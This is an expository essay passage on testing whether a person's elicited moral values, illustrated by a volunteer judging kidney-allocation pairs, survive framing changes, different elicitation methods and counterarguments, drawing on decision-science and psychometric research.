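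The direction of the reversals also helps show whether the new wording caused them. People often care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain, so the new wording should push Ana towards the patient with more years at stake. If all seven reversals went that way, random slips would be a poor explanation. Her reversals on the unchanged pairs would go the same way if she had changed her mind since the first session, so the researchers should check that they don't.

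Unfamiliar wording might also cause more slips because it takes more effort to read. A third set of pairs, in which a patient "would live ten years longer", could control for this because the wording is new but still describes a gain.

Even a real framing effect might leave the principle intact. To check, the researchers can fit the weighted sum separately to Ana's answers under each wording. Suppose she treats a year of life as worth 1.5 years of waiting when the screen describes gains, and 2.5 years when it describes losses. Years of life outweigh years waited in both cases, so the principle holds, but a program that needs the exact exchange rate would have two conflicting figures. If the figure were 0.8 under one of the wordings, the principle would fail.

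As with the retest, Ana could pass too easily, either by remembering her old answers or by looking only at the patients' ages, which the new wording doesn't change.

### When different words mean different things

The main objection to this test is that the two descriptions may not be equivalent, so it may be reasonable to respond to them differently.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie developed one version of the objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two logically equivalent sentences can give a listener different information, because speakers choose their words for reasons that listeners can often infer. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full earlier, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the glass's history. The disease problem may have a related flaw, since someone could read "200 people will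 be saved" as meaning at least 200.

For Ana, "would lose ten years" might suggest that a patient will die very soon without the kidney, while "would gain ten years" might suggest a fairly healthy patient who would live even longer with it. If she cares about who is in most danger, she has a good reason to answer differently. The researchers can prevent these inferences by adding the missing facts to both versions, for example that the patient would live 12 years with the kidney and 2 without it. They can also tell her that a computer picked the wording at random, so it conveys nothing about the patient. If her answers then match, she was probably responding to implied information.

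In *Frame It Again* (2020), José Luis Bermúdez makes the more radical argument that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even when she knows that they describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. He can see the act as murdering his child or as obeying a goddess, and each description brings out a real reason that the other leaves in the background. Similarly, "lost" might draw Ana's attention to what a patient could be deprived of, and "gained" to how much good the kidney would do.

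This plausibly explains why difficult choices feel difficult. But only one patient can have the kidney, and rewording the file does not strengthen that patient's claim. If both reasons matter, Ana should consider both before she answers. The researchers could show her the two descriptions together and repeat some of these combined screens later. Stable answers to the combined screens would be better evidence of her values than her answers to either wording alone.

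### Who decides what is irrelevant

Researchers have to decide in advance which differences in presentation should not matter. Some cases are easy, since hardly anyone thinks a patient's position on the screen should affect who gets a kidney. But researchers who assume without argument that "gained" and "lost" are equivalent may count a reasonable distinction as a mistake.

Gambling experiments have the same problem. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used a pair of gambles that each had a 20% chance of paying €30. The first had a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for the second, so the first was better on the odds alone. But a single random number between 1 and 100 determined both payoffs, and the first gamble paid nothing whenever the second paid €30. Someone who chose the first might therefore learn that she had missed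 out on €30. In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second gamble. This choice is a mistake if only the odds matter, but someone who wanted to avoid regret may have had a good reason for it.

It seems best to let Ana decide whether the wording should matter, as long as she does so before she knows which answer would defend her earlier choices. The researchers could ask her at the start whether it should make any difference if a file describes years gained or years lost. If she says no, they can hold her to her own standard. If they ask only after she has contradicted herself, she may invent a distinction to explain it.

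How the elicited value will be used also matters. A program that receives only age, years waited and years gained cannot represent the wording. If Ana insists that the wording matters, the program leaves out one of her reasons, and fitting it to more of her answers won't supply the missing reason.

### Setting conflicting cases aside

Suppose Ana agrees that the wording should not affect her answers, but it does. The simplest remedy is to ignore the seven pairs on which her answers conflict and fit the principle to the rest. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar formal rule, which draws conclusions only where a person's choices do not conflict.

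The conflicting pairs are probably mostly close calls, which are the most informative ones. If the researchers drop them, the remaining answers will look more orderly and the program may seem more accurate than it is. Reporting a range is better. Suppose Ana consistently favours the patient with more years to gain when each year gained is set against less than one year of waiting, and the patient with the longer wait when it is set against more than three. Her answers then show only that her exchange rate is between one and three years of waiting per year gained.

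### Learning from people who answer consistently

Researchers can estimate a group's preferences from the people whose choices the wording did not affect. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) sets out conditions under which the group's choices reveal these people's preferences, even if each person saw only one wording.

The key assumption is frame monotonicity, which means that a frame may push people towards an option or leave them unaffected, but never pushes anyone the other way. Suppose a is the share of people who choose an option under the frame that favours it, and b is the share who choose it under the other frame. Under monotonicity, the b people who choose it despite the unfavourable frame would choose it under either. The 1 − a people who reject it despite the favourable frame would reject it under either. So among people who answer consistently,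 the share who prefer the option is

b / (b + 1 − a).

In the disease problem, a is 0.72 and b is 0.22, so half of the students would have answered consistently. Of these, 0.22 / 0.50, or 44%, preferred the certain program. A slight majority of the consistent students therefore preferred the gamble, even though 72% of the students given one wording chose the certain program.

The calculation also assumes that the frame a person sees is unrelated to her preferences, which random assignment ensures, and that consistent choices reflect real preferences. The second assumption could fail if people are consistent because they follow a crude rule. Monotonicity may also fail, because someone who notices that a description seems designed to sell one program might choose the other out of suspicion.

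The preferences of the other half are harder to estimate. If all of them prefer the certain program, 72% of the whole group does, and if none of them do, only 22% does. To narrow that range, we would need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to framing. If the two are unrelated, 44% of the whole group prefers the certain program, but people may be sensitive to the wording because their preferences are weak or because they have never thought about the question. *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, the published version of the paper, provides tools for studying this relationship and illustrates them with automatic enrolment in pension plans. In that example, people reveal their preference if they would join a plan without being enrolled or would leave it if they were enrolled. The rest accept whichever default their employer chose.

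None of this can settle what Ana values. If her answers are inconsistent, knowing that 44% of consistent people would agree with one of them does not tell us which one reflects her values.

### Showing people the conflict

Ana can also look at her two answers side by side and decide whether to change one. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices between retirement investment plans that led to different yearly incomes after age 65. They presented the choices in seven formats, including a two-stage gamble and a single-stage gamble with the same overall odds. In one example, 25% of students chose a particular plan in the two-stage format and 43% chose it in the single-stage format.

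When a student had made different choices in two formats, the screen showed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify this. The student could change one choice, both or neither. The researchers mixed in pairs on which the student had been consistent. They invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later to repeat the whole procedure, and 237 came.

These 237 students initially made inconsistent choices in 22.4% of the comparisons where inconsistency was possible. By the end of the second session, the rate had fallen to 8.4%. On average, they revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs towards consistency, but changed only 1.9% of already consistent pairs. So the students did not change their answers merely because someone invited them to.

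The students may still have felt pressure to be consistent. The comparison with consistent pairs cannot rule this out, because a student who wanted to look consistent would leave those pairs alone. The stability of the revised choices is a better check. The students' choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time before they reconsidered them and 72.2% afterwards. For students who saw the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. This suggests that reconsidering brought them closer to a settled view, though the improvement is small compared with the drop in inconsistency.

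The students did not resolve every conflict. When they kept different choices, they said 57% of the time that the situations really were different and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good. One kind of inconsistency did not become less common, with a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. The results section describes students choosing differently at a later stage depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment to get there. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that students may have compared the outcome with what they had given up, which could be a genuine preference. But a specific model of this idea predicted that such students would take more risks, and about as many took fewer risks as took more.

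Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment with real money. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first decided whether each of six standard rules of rational choice should be used to make some of their choices for them. They accepted these rules about 85% of the time and deliberately absurd opposites of them only about 10% of the time. When they then chose between gambles, they broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is further evidence that endorsing a principle does little to predict whether a person's choices follow it.

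Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants the 468 cases in which their choices had broken a rule they had accepted. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. Whether they left a conflict in place depended heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Violations | Kept the conflict | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule |
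|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same two gambles come up again | 52 | 13% | 79% | 0% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 41 | 17% | 66% | 5% |
| The favourite of three options still wins when one of the others is removed | 63 | 19% | 78% | 2% |
| Replacing an outcome that two gambles share does not change which is better | 22 | 41% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is better | 96 | 47% | 34% | 16% |
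| Prefer a gamble that gives a better chance of reaching any given prize | 194 | 49% | 29% | 21% |

The participants mostly resolved conflicts with the first three rules, which are easy to check. The last three involve combining probabilities, so participants may have kept those conflicts because they did not understand them. They may also have become tired. They left 31% of conflicts in place the first time they had to reconsider a particular rule and 40% the last time, but the difference could be due to chance.

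*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* gives some evidence that difficulty matters. It split one of the harder rules into small steps, and inconsistency fell to 11% or less on every step except the one about giving up a safe investment. But the students also had two long sessions and several chances to revise, so the simpler steps may not fully explain the drop.

More recent work makes the case for mistakes look weaker. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, when people resolved a conflict between their choices and an absurd rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time, so some people apparently defer to almost any rule they have accepted. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyses the data one rule at a time and finds that people were clearly more likely to revise their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its absurd opposite for only two of the six rules,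 the one about A, B and C and the one about removing an option. Hardly anyone had accepted the opposite of the rule about repeated choices, so that comparison could not show much.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. People who had accepted and broken the rule revised 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the rule's absurd opposite. The difference supports the original finding, but 21% is far below the rate in the earlier laboratory study. About half of the participants had accepted the absurd rule, so many were probably not reading carefully.

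Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look more attractive, and chose gambles where avoiding regret was a reason to break a rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the rule, and as intentional if she kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Their gambles gave people better reasons to break the rules than most choices do, so this figure should not be read as a general rate. But it suggests that when Ana keeps a conflict, nobody should assume she has failed to understand it.

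The researchers could show Ana the seven conflicting pairs in both wordings, along with some pairs on which she was consistent, and let her keep or change any answer. They should save the original answers, because reconsidering can change what a person wants as well as correct errors. When the Cornell students explained their revisions, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. If Ana's revised answers lead to a different principle, that principle needs its own retest, preferably on new pairs and after a few weeks.

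## Agreement between different ways of eliciting the same value

So far, Ana has only chosen between two patients, and part of what looks like a value may be a habit she has when choosing. The next test uses a different method, such as asking her to divide 100 points among age, years gained and years waited, or having an interviewer ask her how a hospital should decide. Psychologists call it convergence when different methods give matching results for the same value.

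Suppose Ana tells the interviewer that a kidney should go where it will do the most good, and that time spent waiting should also count, but less. This matches the principle the program inferred from her choices. But most volunteers might say the same thing whatever they had chosen, and then we would learn little about her from the match. We need to know how well the two methods agree across many people, and whether they agree about this value in particular.

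### Two values measured in two ways

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the standard way to test whether different methods elicit the same value. Campbell and Fiske argued that every score reflects both the thing measured and the method used to measure it. A single method cannot separate the two, so they proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

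Imagine that 200 volunteers, including Ana, make the 60 choices and then talk to an interviewer. The researchers score how much each person cares about life-years and about waiting time, once from the choices and once from the interview. The correlations in this table are invented, and the figures in brackets are the reliabilities of the four scores.

| | Life-years, choices | Waiting, choices | Life-years, interview | Waiting, interview |
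|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years, choices | (0.80) | | | |
| Waiting, choices | 0.30 | (0.75) | | |
| Life-years, interview | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0.60) | |
| Waiting, interview | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.65) |

Convergence is the correlation between two scores for the same value from different methods, here 0.45 for life-years and 0.40 for waiting. Both should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different values measured by different methods, which are 0.10 and 0.12. If the life-years score from the choices had correlated just as well with the waiting score from the interviews, the two methods would share something other than life-years. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed this comparison.

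A stricter requirement is that 0.45 and 0.40 should also exceed 0.30 and 0.35, the correlations between different values measured by the same method. The invented data meet this requirement, though only narrowly for waiting. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the values to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use, but two values are too few to show much of a pattern.

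The table also gives a rough idea of how much agreement comes from sharing a format or instrument, which is called shared method variance. The two values correlate at about 0.1 across methods, but at 0.30 or 0.35 within one method. The people and the values are the same, so the extra 0.2 or so is probably shared method variance. Both methods could easily produce it. The standard model fits smaller weights to people who choose inconsistently, so careless volunteers would score low on both values. In the interviews, talkative volunteers would give the researchers more to score on every topic.

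A researcher with only the interviews might conclude from the 0.35 that people who care about life-years also tend to care about waiting. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case where a similar mistake could have happened. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to their fathers and attitudes to their bosses correlated at 0.64, which looks like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. But when the same people described their bosses by ticking traits on a checklist, their answers correlated at −0.10 with what they had said about their bosses in the interviews.

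The researchers should score concern for youth as a third value in Ana's case, because the most likely mistake is to conclude that she values life-years when she really favours the young. If the life-years score from the choices correlated at 0.20 with the interview score for life-years but at 0.50 with the interview score for youth, the choices would probably be measuring concern for youth instead. Researchers can only show that a measure differs from the values they compared it with, and they can never compare it with every rival value.

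All these correlations describe the group. Even if the two methods rank 200 people in much the same order, Ana's two scores may be far apart.

### How much disagreement random error can cause

Random error lowers the correlation between two methods, so 0.45 understates how closely they are related. Suppose each score is a true score plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then leave the covariance of the two scores unchanged but widen the spread of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks:

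observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

The attenuation formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities. For life-years, that square root is √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.69, so the choices and interviews would correlate at only 0.69 even if they measured exactly the same thing. The estimated true correlation is 0.45 / 0.69, or about 0.65. This is higher than the observed 0.45, but about 58% of the true variation in one score is still unrelated to the other (1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58).

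Sometimes the correlation stays low even after correcting for unreliability. In a study from the 1930s that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings had a reliability of 0.82 and the test 0.28, and correcting for both raises the correlation to only about 0.27. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, so the children were probably recording a general impression of each other.

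The correction depends heavily on the reliabilities, which researchers may get wrong. If the interview's reliability were 0.40 rather than 0.60, the corrected figure for life-years would be about 0.80. What a reliability covers also depends on how it was measured. If the 0.60 came from two people scoring the same transcripts, it would reflect their disagreements but not what Ana might have said on another day. Ana's 85% retest agreement can't go into the formula because reliability here concerns differences between people.

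### Behaviour against self-description

Studies of attitudes to risk provide evidence on a much larger scale than the kidney studies. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from long-running surveys, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of how people feel about risk or act on it. They sorted the measures into three types. Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks. Frequency measures record how often people say they do risky things, such as drinking. Behavioural measures come from tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

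| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same type | The same, corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last column applies the attenuation formula to the averages. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Bagaïni and colleagues conclude that the measures may not capture the same thing and question whether risk preference is a single coherent trait.

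About three quarters of the variation in a typical behavioural measure was random error, compared with about 40% for people's descriptions of themselves. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check what people say against what they do. The behavioural measures were less reliable despite a seeming advantage, since most of them combined several trials while most of the self-descriptions were single questions.

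Bagaïni and colleagues suggest a few reasons. A laboratory task is tightly structured, which may push everyone towards similar behaviour and leave little difference between people to measure. Someone who is poor at arithmetic may choose differently for that reason alone. A person who rates her own willingness to take risks can draw on years of memories, while a task records a few minutes of behaviour. None of this shows that the self-descriptions are more accurate, since a fixed self-image can also produce steady answers.

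Unreliability explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Behavioural tasks agreed with each other nearly as well as their noise allowed, which is why the corrected figure is 0.80. This estimate is rough, because small changes in a low reliability move it a lot, and nearly all the tasks were about money. Propensity and behavioural measures could have correlated at √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, if they measured the same thing, but their correlation was at most 0.1. Noise explains even less of the disagreement between propensity and frequency measures. Both were fairly reliable and could have correlated at about 0.60, but their correlation was also only about 0.1.

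Bagaïni and colleagues also checked whether more reliable measures agreed better with each other. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, accounted for 11%. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because the measures capture different things. For example, how often someone drives dangerously depends on whether she has a car, and how much she drinks may depend on addiction as well as on her taste for risk.

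People's descriptions of their values can agree with their choices. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people who chose between homes were fairly good at reporting what had mattered to them. But they were describing choices they had just made, whereas the risk surveys compared answers to a question about life in general with responses to a lottery. So if the interviewer asks Ana about fairness in medicine and the program analyses her choices about kidneys, a mismatch may only show that she has more specific views about kidneys.

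Researchers can also make behavioural measures less noisy by repeating them. If the errors are independent, averaging five equivalent tasks with a reliability of 0.25 gives a reliability of (5 × 0.25) / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or about 0.63, which is as reliable as the typical self-description. Ana's 60 choices may well be more reliable than a short lottery task, but the researchers should check this before they use her choices to overrule what she said in the interview.

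### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

Two methods can disagree even when a person uses both on the same options within minutes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, a later paper on such effects, gives the example of a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10 and a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. Most people choose the first bet, but most put a higher price on the second when they have to price each one, a pattern called preference reversal.

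According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, over half of responses can be reversals when researchers design the bets to produce them, and people attend to different features of the bets when choosing than when pricing. Naming a price in dollars may well draw attention to the dollar payoffs. A competing explanation is that people see the bets side by side when they choose but consider each one separately when they price it. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports evidence against this, since people reversed themselves just as much when the researchers made the bets easier to compare during pricing.

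Ana could do the same with kidneys. Suppose one patient would gain ten years of life from a transplant and has waited one year, while another would gain six and has waited five. Ana gives the kidney to the first. Later, the researchers ask how long the second patient would need to have waited for the two claims to be equal, and she says four years. He has already waited five, so by this answer he should have received the kidney.

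*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* calls preference reversals a clear departure from rationality, because one option cannot be both better and worse than another in the same respect. That argument applies to settled views, but people can also give an answer by mistake. Some economists see reversals as evidence that people have no stable preferences to measure, and instead construct preferences as they answer. Before accepting that, we should ask how many reversals random error alone would produce.

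In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue that two elicitation methods can give different results even when preferences are stable. Earlier studies usually compared the share of people who chose the safer bet with the share whose prices favoured it, and took any difference as a sign of unstable preferences. But suppose everybody prefers the safer bet, and people slip 10% of the time when choosing and 35% of the time when pricing. Then 90% will choose the safer bet and only 65% will price it higher, though nobody's preference has changed. If an individual's slips are symmetrical, stability requires only that both methods favour the same bet more than half the time. When people differ from one another, stable preferences are consistent with an even wider range of group results.

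O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 experiments from the older literature and 424 from two recent papers. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as the conventional view predicts. Yet 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

This offers limited reassurance, because so many results are compatible with stable preferences that few experiments could clearly contradict them. The more recent experiments had collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups of data. But choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. The direction depended partly on the bet offered as the alternative to a sure amount. People tended to be more cautious when choosing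 if the bet had two possible outcomes, and more cautious when valuing if it had three.

The stricter test assumes that preferences and errors are normally distributed, so some of the rejections may have occurred because that assumption is false. Still, it seems that choices and valuations differ, and that no simple correction will turn one into the other. Subtracting a standard "pricing effect" from Ana's answers would quite possibly make them worse.

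The same reasoning gives a realistic standard for Ana. Her retest suggested that her choices match her settled view about 92% of the time. Suppose that repeating the waiting-time questions shows those answers match it only 80% of the time. Even if both methods reveal the same settled view, they will favour the same patient in only

0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.20 ≈ 75%

of pairs. The attenuation formula gives the same ceiling in terms of Cohen's kappa. The two methods have retest kappas of 0.70 and 0.36, so the highest kappa they can reach with each other is √(0.70 × 0.36), or about 0.50, which is 75% agreement. If the methods agreed on 13 of 20 pairs, there would be no cause for alarm, since random errors would produce agreement that low about a fifth of the time.

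### Questionnaires, dilemmas and chats

Values in the everyday sense, such as security or tradition, are harder to compare across methods than bets, because researchers have to decide what would count as acting on them. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked people to fill in a 40-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire and then respond to more than 100 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each dilemma offered four actions, which language models had written to represent different values. Among the 47 of 55 participants who had paid enough attention, the correlation between questionnaire and dilemma values was 0.41, which Huang and colleagues describe as a gap between knowing and acting.

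That description seems too strong. Picking an action from a list is still an answer on a survey, and participants didn't have to live with the result. An action can also appeal to someone for reasons unrelated to the value it is meant to represent. A person who cares deeply about tradition may see nothing useful in the traditional answer to a question about credit-card debt.

The figure of 0.41 also appears to be a correlation between the group's average scores on ten values under the two methods. If so, it doesn't measure how closely each person's answers matched. Random error would be unlikely to explain the low figure, because errors mostly cancel out in an average over 47 people. More likely, the two methods raise scores on different values for almost everyone. But a correlation based on ten points is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8.

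Individual answers were also fairly noisy. When five dilemmas were repeated with the options in a different order, participants chose the same action 69% of the time. If all four options were equally attractive, chance agreement would be 25%, which gives a kappa of about 0.59. Anyone repeating the study should report each person's correlation separately and judge it against a ceiling based on that person's consistency.

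A language model can also infer values from conversations about other things. In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people chat with a companion chatbot called Day for about a month, without asking them to discuss their values. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire on that person's behalf, and the participants filled it in themselves. The two sets of scores, aggregated by value, correlated at about 0.58. On a six-point scale, individual answers matched exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time.

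Coming within one point is easier than it sounds, since two sets of random answers would do so 44% of the time. For independence of thought, 75% of answers were within one point, but the weighted kappa was only 0.01. Presumably nearly everyone rated it highly, so the model could come close without learning anything about the individual. For humility, only 59% of answers were that close, but the kappa was 0.48, the highest of the 19 values. Priorities that most people share, such as putting kindness above power, may also explain much of the overall correlation. Researchers could test this by comparing each person's questionnaire with the profile that the model inferred for somebody else.

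The model sometimes used the fact that a participant had not mentioned something as evidence about his values. One participant rated the security of his country at 5 out of 6, while the model rated it at 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the explanation, he decided that the model's rating was right. Another participant was less impressed that the model's rating of his interest in wealth was based partly on a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch.

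At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI in general can understand human values, which does not mean they found their own profiles accurate. When participants compared two unlabelled charts, 15 of 20 thought the one from their own questionnaire represented them better than the model's. But the man who changed his mind about security shows how a fluent explanation can persuade someone without further evidence. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that participants' judgements may reflect how persuasive an explanation is rather than how accurate it is.

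The questionnaire answers can't be assumed correct either. One participant realised from the model's reasoning that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* (Thompson, 2026) explains that Campbell thought psychologists always face this problem, because they can only check one imperfect measure against others.

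When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that both may be inadequate, that one may be measuring something else, or that the supposed trait may not be a single thing. For Ana, the third possibility would mean that "concern for life-years" covers two separate tendencies, one that guides her when she has two patients in front of her and one that guides her when she talks about hospitals in general. The researchers should not adjust the interview scores to match the choices. Thompson describes a similar argument about measurements of past climates, where keeping the methods separate stops an unknown error in one from spreading to the others.

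### Several methods, one language model

Suppose a language model writes three principles for Ana, one each from her choices, her interview and a questionnaire. Each principle gives years of life gained more weight than years waited. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same model interpreted all three sources. If the model tends to assume that people want to save as many years of life as possible, its interpretations will lean that way whenever the evidence is thin. It could also misread sympathy for the young as concern about years gained in all three sources.

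Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, a 2026 paper, built a multitrait-multimethod matrix with three language models as the methods. The models rated 1,626 occupations on six kinds of vocational interest. Ratings of the same interest by different models correlated at 0.95 on average, and ratings of different interests by different models at about −0.06. This is an excellent result by Campbell and Fiske's standards, but the paper treats it as agreement between models, not evidence of accuracy, because the models had partly overlapping training data and worked from the same prompt. Huang and colleagues also gave their dilemmas to ten language models from American and Chinese companies. The value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from strongly negative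 to almost perfect.

A matrix can fail to reveal a shared error. If a model exaggerates everyone's concern for life-years by the same amount, the correlations do not change, even though every statement it writes may be wrong. Errors that differ from person to person but stay the same across sources raise the correlations. For example, the model may guess people's values from their age or the way they write, and make the same guesses whichever source it reads. Suppose 30% of the variation in its scores comes from the values themselves, 50% from these guesses, and 20% from independent noise. Scores from two sources would then correlate at 0.80, but most of that agreement would come from the guesses.

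Researchers can check whether the agreement is specific to Ana by comparing the principle from her choices with principles that the model writes from other volunteers' interviews. If these match nearly as often as the principle from her own interview does, the agreement reflects the model's tendencies or views that most people share, and is poor evidence about Ana. Researchers can also ask the model for a principle without giving it any answers, to see which principle it produces by default.

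Methods that have less in common would be better still. An ordinary statistical program could estimate the weights from Ana's choices, while a person who has not seen the results scores the interview. Campbell and Fiske recommend varying both the data sources and the scoring, and they regard agreement between two clearly distinct methods as enough to establish convergence.

How different the methods need to be depends on which mistake the researchers are worried about. Thompson discusses the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account, in which a new method adds to the evidence if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier methods left open. An interview in which Ana talks about "people with their lives ahead of them" doesn't show whether she favors youth or years gained, even though an interview is very different from a choice task. Twenty new pairs in which the older patient would gain more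 years could show this, even though Ana would again be choosing between two patients on a screen.

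## Persistence after hearing counterarguments

Ana has judged the same pairs twice, read reworded versions of them and talked to an interviewer, but nobody has argued with her yet, so she may have had the same considerations in mind throughout. If she has never thought about what her principle would mean for a patient of 70, she could pass all these tests and still change her mind the first time someone raises the point. In the next test, the researchers raise it and see whether her judgements persist.

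### Running the test on Ana

The researchers begin with 60 new pairs of patients, in which one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer. The patient with more to gain is younger in 20 of the pairs, the same age in 20 and older in 20. Ana judges all of them. A week later she reads the objection that her principle, ranking patients by years gained, disadvantages older people. A kidney might give a 35-year-old 20 more years and a 70-year-old only six, so the older patient would lose to almost any younger one, through no fault of her own.

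Ana then judges the 60 pairs again before she reads any other objections. Those objections should come from several sides. A defender of the queue could say dialysis is hard on people, and those who have waited longest have endured the most of it. Someone who thinks every patient has an equal claim could argue for a lottery. A critic from the opposite side could say the principle is too generous to the old, because a 30-year-old has had less life than a 60-year-old even if both would gain ten years. If every objection favoured the longer wait, Ana might change her answers just because she could tell which answers the researchers wanted.

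The researchers should ask about the cases, because asking whether the principle still sounds right would only elicit her endorsement again. They also shouldn't ask whether an objection *would* change her mind. UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* reports Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton's finding that people said they would revise their political beliefs if given evidence, but mostly didn't when they received it.

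A control group reads an irrelevant text of the same length as the objection. Suppose the people who read the objection chose the patient with more years to gain in 74% of pairs before reading it and 63% after, while the control group went from 74% to 72%. The objection then accounts for a drop of about nine percentage points, rather than the 11 the researchers would have estimated without a control group. Rehren (2020) compared several types of moral judgement over time and found that changes were not easily explained by people changing their minds in light of reasons, so some changes will occur whatever people read.

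Reading about canals doesn't prompt the control group to think harder about kidneys, though, and that alone may change some answers. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. A second control group could therefore spend the same time writing down their own reasons. Everyone judges the pairs again a few weeks later, without rereading anything.

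The three kinds of pairs help show how Ana understood the objection. Suppose she switches away from the patient with more years to gain on seven of the 20 pairs in which that patient is younger, on one of the same-age pairs and on none of the others. At her usual rate of reversals, random slips would produce a net move of seven pairs in that direction less than once in a thousand tries. Seven of the eight changes are also on pairs in which the patient with more years to gain is younger, where the objection should affect her choices.

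Her reaction might even help show whether she values youth or years gained. If she simply favours the young, older patients losing out is no objection, because that is what she wanted. If she cares about years gained, their loss is a side effect she may want to limit. But she might also favour the young without having noticed, and be embarrassed when someone points it out.

### Judgements that survive argument

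In the best-known research on arguing with people about their moral judgements, the arguments changed few minds. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An experimenter then played devil's advocate against anyone who disapproved, mainly by pointing out that nobody had been harmed. The share of the 31 students who thought the act was OK rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, without having reasons for it. If it is common, persistence is very weak evidence that a judgement is well grounded.

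Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offered a simpler explanation, that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was 25. The claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them averaged 20.

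They then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their judgement, and 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, most of them were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all 17 admitted they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

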